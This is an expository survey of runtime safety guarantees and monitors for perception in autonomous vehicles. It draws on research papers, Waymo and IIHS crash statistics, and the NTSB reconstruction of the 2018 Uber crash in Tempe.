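Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the learned set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2 percent of cases. When the true state is outside the set, the vehicle gets no warning, and even its most cautious assumption may be too optimistic. Since every row used the same perception networks and correction, the controller must also affect the outcome. Some controllers may tolerate more violations, or keep the vehicle in positions where violations are rarer.

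The 33 drives recovered by the correction took on average 2.8 percent longer than drives with perfect perception. This average can hide brief, strong reactions. In one example, the set widened where the road began to curve more sharply, and the vehicle steered much harder than it needed to.

### Earlier guarantees for control from images

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) had already combined learned perception with a robust controller for a vehicle whose dynamics are known. The guarantee requires perception to vary smoothly with the state and the training data to lie close to the states the vehicle visits.

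For example, suppose the error is at most 0.5 m at every training position and changes by at most 0.1 m for each metre the vehicle moves. Within 2 m of a training position, the error is then at most 0.7 m, but at 20 m the bound grows to 2.5 m. The controller must therefore keep the vehicle near its training data, or the bound becomes too loose to justify the controller. A sudden change, such as glare that appears at one particular angle, breaks the smoothness condition.

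A group at Northwestern University took another approach. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, first use network verification to bound how much a disturbed image can change the estimate. They then calculate every state that the vehicle could reach with that error. For example, suppose a controller removes a fifth of the estimated distance from the lane centre at each step, and the estimate is off by at most 0.3 m. If eₖ is the largest possible distance from the centre at step k, then

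eₖ₊₁ = 0.8eₖ + 0.2 · 0.3

A vehicle that starts within 0.3 m of the centre therefore stays within 0.3 m, even if every error has the worst possible sign.

This calculation assumes that the network is exactly right when the image has no disturbance, which nobody can guarantee for a road perception network. The Northwestern group says its approach extends to networks with a known error bound, but finding such a bound is generally very hard. The group also tested the two steps separately, without connecting a camera to a vehicle. The perception test used a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even.

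### Checking a contract in a new environment

A contract learned in clear weather may fail in fog. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (August 2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues reduce the guarantee when the new environment does not match the one in which the contract was learned.

Peper and colleagues first build a model of the vehicle from recorded runs. Suppose the network overestimates distance by more than 2 m in 4 percent of the recorded frames, but the data are limited, so the true rate could be between 3 and 5 percent. The model, an interval Markov decision process, keeps this whole range instead of a single value. They then use a program called a probabilistic model checker to find the highest probability of failure that the ranges allow. Finally, they use runs from the new environment to calculate the probability that the true rates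 there lie within the original ranges.

The result contains two probabilities, for instance 85 percent confidence that the vehicle completes its task safely at least 99 percent of the time. In the other 15 percent of cases, the model does not describe the new environment and the 99 percent figure no longer applies. A mismatch can be harmless. If the network overestimates distance in only 1 percent of frames in the new town, that rate is also outside the range from 3 to 5 percent, but the vehicle is probably safer there.

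The third step needs labelled data from the new environment, meaning true states as well as estimates. This is consistent with the impossibility results for unlabelled data described earlier. The method works offline, so it cannot assess a fog bank that a vehicle has just entered. Peper and colleagues tested it on an artificial waypoint-following task and on "mountain car", a standard simulation of a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In both, the third step reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

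### A verified controller in reserve

Engineers can also prepare a fallback controller for when perception violates its contract. The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one. A decision rule switches control to the simpler one when the vehicle is about to leave the region where that controller can keep it safe.

The fallback controller must therefore take over early enough. In the stopping example, this means at least 43.3 m before the stationary car. If it takes over at 40 m, the vehicle hits the car at 6.3 m/s, even though the fallback works perfectly.

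Simplex was designed to handle faulty controllers, and it doesn't protect a vehicle from faulty perception if both controllers use the same estimates. If the network misses a car, that car won't trigger a switch to the fallback, which wouldn't brake for it anyway. The fallback needs its own way of detecting obstacles, preferably one that engineers can analyse.

### A lidar detector with known limits

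In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) analysed such a detector, Depth Clustering, which is a lidar algorithm with no neural network. A lidar has a vertical stack of laser beams, and the algorithm compares the points that neighbouring beams hit. The line from one point to the next has a slope of 0° on a flat road and 90° on the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than 10° between successive pairs of points, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

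Bansal and colleagues proved that the algorithm always detects a vertical obstacle if two neighbouring beams hit it. The slope rises from 0° on the road to 90° on the obstacle, with one intermediate slope from the last road point to the first obstacle point. Whatever the intermediate slope is, at least one of the two changes is 45° or more, which is enough for the algorithm to detect the obstacle. Beams 0.3° apart are about 21 cm apart at 40 m, so at that distance two of them always hit an obstacle at least 42 cm high.

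With the lidar settings of the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded drives, the minimum detectable height was below 0.5 m everywhere within the 75 m range. The paper extends the proof to sloping obstacles, gaps under a vehicle, hills and small range errors. The guarantee still requires that:

- beams return from the first solid surface they hit, which can fail in rain, fog or dust, or on transparent or very dark surfaces
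- the obstacle is wide enough, almost 18 cm at 75 m
- at least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. The detector passed an automatic check for 7,402 of these. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. They attributed 153 of the failed checks to labels that were too large or misplaced, and ten to a single vehicle that the detector had split in two.

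The result is impressive, but the review examined only the apparent failures and not the 7,402 passes, where an inaccurate label could have made a poor detection look correct. Many of the 7,565 obstacles were the same object in successive frames, so the test contained far fewer independent cases. The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from the road. Depth Clustering then filters noise and groups points into objects, and an error in either step could still remove an obstacle.

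### The lidar detector beside a neural one

In *Perception Simplex* (2022), the same group ran this detector alongside Apollo, the neural driving software from the monitor experiments described earlier. If the lidar detector finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed, and the vehicle could hit it before stopping, the safety layer applies the brakes.

The guarantee for stationary obstacles holds only below the speed

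v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the deceleration, L the delay and D the distance available for stopping. This is the stopping calculation solved for speed. For an obstacle 0.75 m high and the simulated lidar, Bansal and colleagues obtained a limit of 17.71 m/s, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m.

They assumed a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, although they cite a running time of 0.04 s for Depth Clustering alone on an embedded computer. With the stopping example's deceleration of 6 m/s² and delay of 0.5 s, the limit falls to 13.2 m/s. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts a 100 m lidar range to 10 m, which lowers the limit further, to 8.3 m/s. Dense fog cuts the range to 1 m, but the simulated lidar's lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 m ahead, so the guarantee fails at any speed.

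The simulations covered eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and ten distances from 10 to 100 m to a vehicle in the lane. Bansal and colleagues compared three configurations: Apollo alone, immediate full braking, and Perception Simplex with the vehicle deliberately removed from Apollo's detections. They ran each combination ten times, for 2,400 runs in total. Perception Simplex had the same outcomes as immediate braking below 17.71 m/s and more collisions above that speed.

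A safety layer that does as well as immediate braking still cannot prevent every collision. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 7.5 m/s² needs 15 m to stop, so it cannot avoid a stationary obstacle that appears 10 m ahead. The guarantee also excludes obstacles that move towards the vehicle or across its path. It covers only missed obstacles, so the safety layer does not intervene if Apollo detects a pedestrian but wrongly predicts that she will wait.

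### Safe commands that lead to the wrong place

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. Tsai and Hariri's *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (June 2026) adds a route check to the usual safety check. Before the vehicle carries out a command, a monitor predicts the next steps and rejects the command if the vehicle would come too close to another car, skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. The fallback controller then slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane.

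Tsai and Hariri inserted faulty commands into a highway simulator and ran each method 108 times:

| Method | Missions completed | Faults detected | Runs entering a restricted area | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| ORCA, collision avoidance only | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Mission monitor | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

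Checking only for collisions did not help, because the faulty commands did not create a collision risk. ORCA activated its fallback about nine times as often as the mission monitor and completed fewer missions. The experiment did not inject perception faults. On a real road, the monitor would need an accurate position to detect whether the vehicle had passed a checkpoint or was about to enter a restricted area, so it would depend on the same estimates as the planner.

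### What a fallback costs

In Perception Simplex, every false obstacle in the vehicle's path can trigger emergency braking. The proof limits missed obstacles but not false ones, and Bansal and colleagues leave that problem to future work. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s when it brakes for a false obstacle, a driver following at the same speed who reacts after 1 s and brakes equally hard will hit it if the gap is less than 20 m.

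Stopping may also be the wrong response to a real obstacle. A stationary vehicle in a fast lane, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing is in danger. Pulling over would often be better, but the fallback would have to find a free shoulder and safely cross lane markings, which Depth Clustering cannot detect.

The detector also doesn't identify what it has found. Bansal and colleagues show that a vehicle can avoid a collision if it knows which areas are occupied, whether by cars, people or walls. That is enough at any one moment, but an object's class helps to predict where it can go next. In the 3.8 s that the vehicle in the stopping example takes to stop, a post stays where it is, a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s covers 7.7 m, and a car accelerating from rest at 3 m/s² covers 22 m. If the fallback cannot tell them apart and allows for a car, it may brake for a post 20 m from its path. If it assumes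 the object is a post, it may fail to brake for a pedestrian about to step into the road.

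## Evidence from public roads and crash investigations

Public roads expose vehicles to failures that the designers of a simulation did not think to include. But serious crashes are so rare per mile that a developer needs to test over an enormous distance to show that a vehicle is safer than a human driver. Public records also list crashes rather than perception errors, and linking a crash to a perception error usually takes a detailed investigation.

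### How many miles prove a low death rate

If a fleet has the same small probability F of a fatal event in every mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−Fn). When Fn = 3, that chance is about 5 percent. Driving n miles without a fatal event therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the fleet's rate is below 3/n fatal events per mile.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that autonomous cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

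If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before a vehicle goes on sale.

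Their calculation assumes that nobody knows anything about the vehicle before its first mile. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose a new vehicle causes either a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers or twice as many, and it then drives 100 million miles without a death. An engineer who was 50 percent confident in the lower rate beforehand should now be 89 percent confident. An initial confidence of 90 percent should rise to almost 99 percent, and one of 10 percent should rise to only 47 percent. Proofs and run-time checks can justify a higher initial confidence.

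### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is very close to 275 million, but it doesn't settle the question of deaths. Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The total also mixes software versions, each of which Waymo approves separately. The fleet drove about 50 million miles from April through June. At that pace, one version would have to stay in service for more than 16 months to reach 275 million.

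The most detailed independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often didn't report crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 incidents from all companies, 159 met or possibly met that standard, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars.

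This table compares crashes per million miles. A rate ratio below 1 means that the driverless cars crashed less often than people.

| Source | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Any that a person would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Teoh and colleagues | With a known injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
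| Teoh and colleagues | Hit the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Teoh and colleagues | With a pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Teoh and colleagues | With a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Waymo | With any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Waymo | With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

The intervals in the last two rows are calculated from Waymo's rates, which correspond to 183 injury crashes and three serious ones. They do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

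The evidence of fewer injury crashes is strong because two different methods give almost the same ratio, even though their underlying rates differ a great deal. The rates differ because Waymo adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people don't report and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to have higher crash rates. Waymo also counts injuries that Teoh and colleagues judged too slight to report.

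The evidence on deaths is weak. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same places would average only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time. The study's figure for pedestrians comes from one crash and its figure for cyclists from three, so both intervals include 1.

Because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, fewer people could get hurt, which biases the comparison in favour of the driverless cars. If crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as those of occupied ones, the number of crashes with a known or possible injury would have risen from 21 to about 29, which would still leave Waymo with a large advantage. The comparison excludes motorways, and none of the cities has much snow.

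Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo answers such objections by saying that it measures the effect on current traffic, and that suitable mileage data for sober or attentive drivers do not exist.

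None of these figures measures perception. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to ten of the 64 crashes, but they did not determine whether it had misjudged a distance, predicted a path wrongly or planned badly. The crash rates also do not show whether a vehicle computes error bounds or optimality certificates as it drives.

### Tempe, 5.6 seconds before impact

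On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s on a dry road with street lighting. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct what the software had computed.

| Time before impact | Class of the object | Predicted path | Action |
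|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
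| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses emergency braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Begins to slow gradually and sounds an alert |

The sensors had therefore detected the woman in good time. The fault lay in how the software predicted her path. It used her assigned class and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It then often treated her as stationary. When the class stayed the same for long enough, it treated her as moving along the neighbouring lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

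The software had detected an emergency by 1.2 s before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The human operator was supposed to intervene, but she was looking down at a television show streaming on her phone, and the software did not alert her when the suppression began. After that second, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 17.4 m/s (39 mph).

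Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact 2.5 s before the collision. Stopping within Uber's limits on deceleration and on how quickly deceleration could increase would have taken about 42 m, so an alarm at that moment would have allowed the car to stop in time if braking began within 0.3 s. At 1.2 s before impact, the car was 22 m away. Even then, full braking after a 0.2 s delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 6.5 m/s, given the deceleration that Tempe police calculated for that road.

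The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its components seem to have worked as designed, but the design was inadequate. ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this type of hazard.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

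### Which checks could have raised an alarm

The answers in this table are inferences from the timeline, not findings of the investigation.

| Check | Alarm in time to stop? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-consistency rule | Yes | The class changed repeatedly from 5.2 s onwards |
| Comparison of radar and lidar | Probably | They gave different classes 5.2 s before impact |
| Check against a known shape | Possibly | A car model should not fit a person with a bicycle, but a distant object returns few lidar points |
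| Conformal set of classes | Possibly | A set with several classes would let the planner allow for several paths, if the calibration data included similar scenes |
| Obstacle detector that ignores class | Probably not | She reached the car's lane only about 1.5 s before impact |
| Optimality certificate | No | The fault was in the prediction rule, not in how well an estimate fitted the data |
| Bound computed from the network | No | It limits changes in the output without testing whether the class is right |

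The temporal rule is the strongest candidate, but a rule against every change of class would also flag many harmless changes in distant detections. Uber already delayed braking by a second because it distrusted its own emergency alarms, and it might have treated a monitor that often raised false alarms the same way.

A narrower rule would ignore an object's class and forbid the software from treating the object as stationary if its measured position keeps moving towards the car's lane. The monitor enforcing this rule would need its own record of positions, because the software it was checking ignored that history after every change of class. The monitor would also have to be connected to the brakes or to a fallback controller. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system was one possible fallback, but it was designed to switch off while Uber's software was being tested.

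### When there is no class to check

This analysis is possible because Uber's software produced a class and a predicted path at each step. An end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into a planned path or a steering command, may produce neither. A rule about changing classes could not then be applied. An optimality certificate would not apply either, because the network doesn't solve an optimisation problem at run time whose solution the software could check.

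A separate lidar detector could still test whether the planned path crosses occupied space, and a verifier could bound how much the command changes over a chosen set of images. If the network also outputs objects and distances, software can compare those with the sensor data, but the planned path may not depend on them. The network could locate a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through her, so a certificate for her position would not guarantee that the path is safe.

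### What investigators and regulators ask for

Later, in 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In 2026, the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo driverless taxi struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Teoh and colleagues mention both cases but do not attribute either to a perception fault. Judging by the Tempe timeline, an investigator deciding whether perception was at fault would need to know when each sensor first detected the person, which class and path the software assigned, and when it began to brake.

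Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In June 2025 it raised the damage threshold for reporting, bringing it closer to the one used for police reports. There is still no national requirement to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend one, along with standard codes for damage, injuries and whether software or a person was in control just before impact. These changes would make crash rate estimates more reliable, but investigators would still need the vehicle's internal records to find perception faults.

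After the Tempe crash, the NTSB made six recommendations, including mandatory safety self-assessments for developers, a review of applications before testing in Arizona, and a complete safety management system at Uber. None was for a run-time check on perception. Investigators also found serious failings in how Uber supervised its operators, and a second attentive person in the car might have prevented the crash without any change to the software.

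Developers can include run-time checks in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to deploy. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide before deployment whether a release is "safe enough", and uses its crash statistics as validation afterwards.

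### Fleet statistics or a check on every output

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that autonomous vehicle technologies should be judged on data from millions of miles instead of on a viral video or an isolated incident. A calculation from Waymo's mileage gives this view considerable support. At an average of 25 mph and ten frames a second, the fleet's 271.3 million miles contain about 390 billion frames. A conformal bound with a miss rate of one in a million would allow about 390,000 misses over that distance, while the fleet had 183 injury crashes. A guarantee on individual estimates is therefore much too weak to establish such a low crash rate by itself.

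One opposing argument is that averages can hide danger in rare situations. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in Infobae that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. Suppose a situation makes up one mile in 10,000. Waymo's fleet would have driven about 27,000 miles in it, and human drivers would have about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. If the driverless car were ten times as dangerous as a person in that situation, we would still expect only one injury crash, which would be impossible to notice among 183.

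IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than human drivers does not by itself make a vehicle safe, and that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

The crash record is better evidence than any run-time guarantee described so far for deciding whether a service should continue in a city where it has driven tens of millions of miles. It is much weaker evidence about a new city or a major software change, and it cannot help a vehicle decide whether to brake for the object in front of it. In Tempe, the car's data contained contradictory classifications for four seconds before the software detected an emergency, and a fleet average could not have detected that contradiction.
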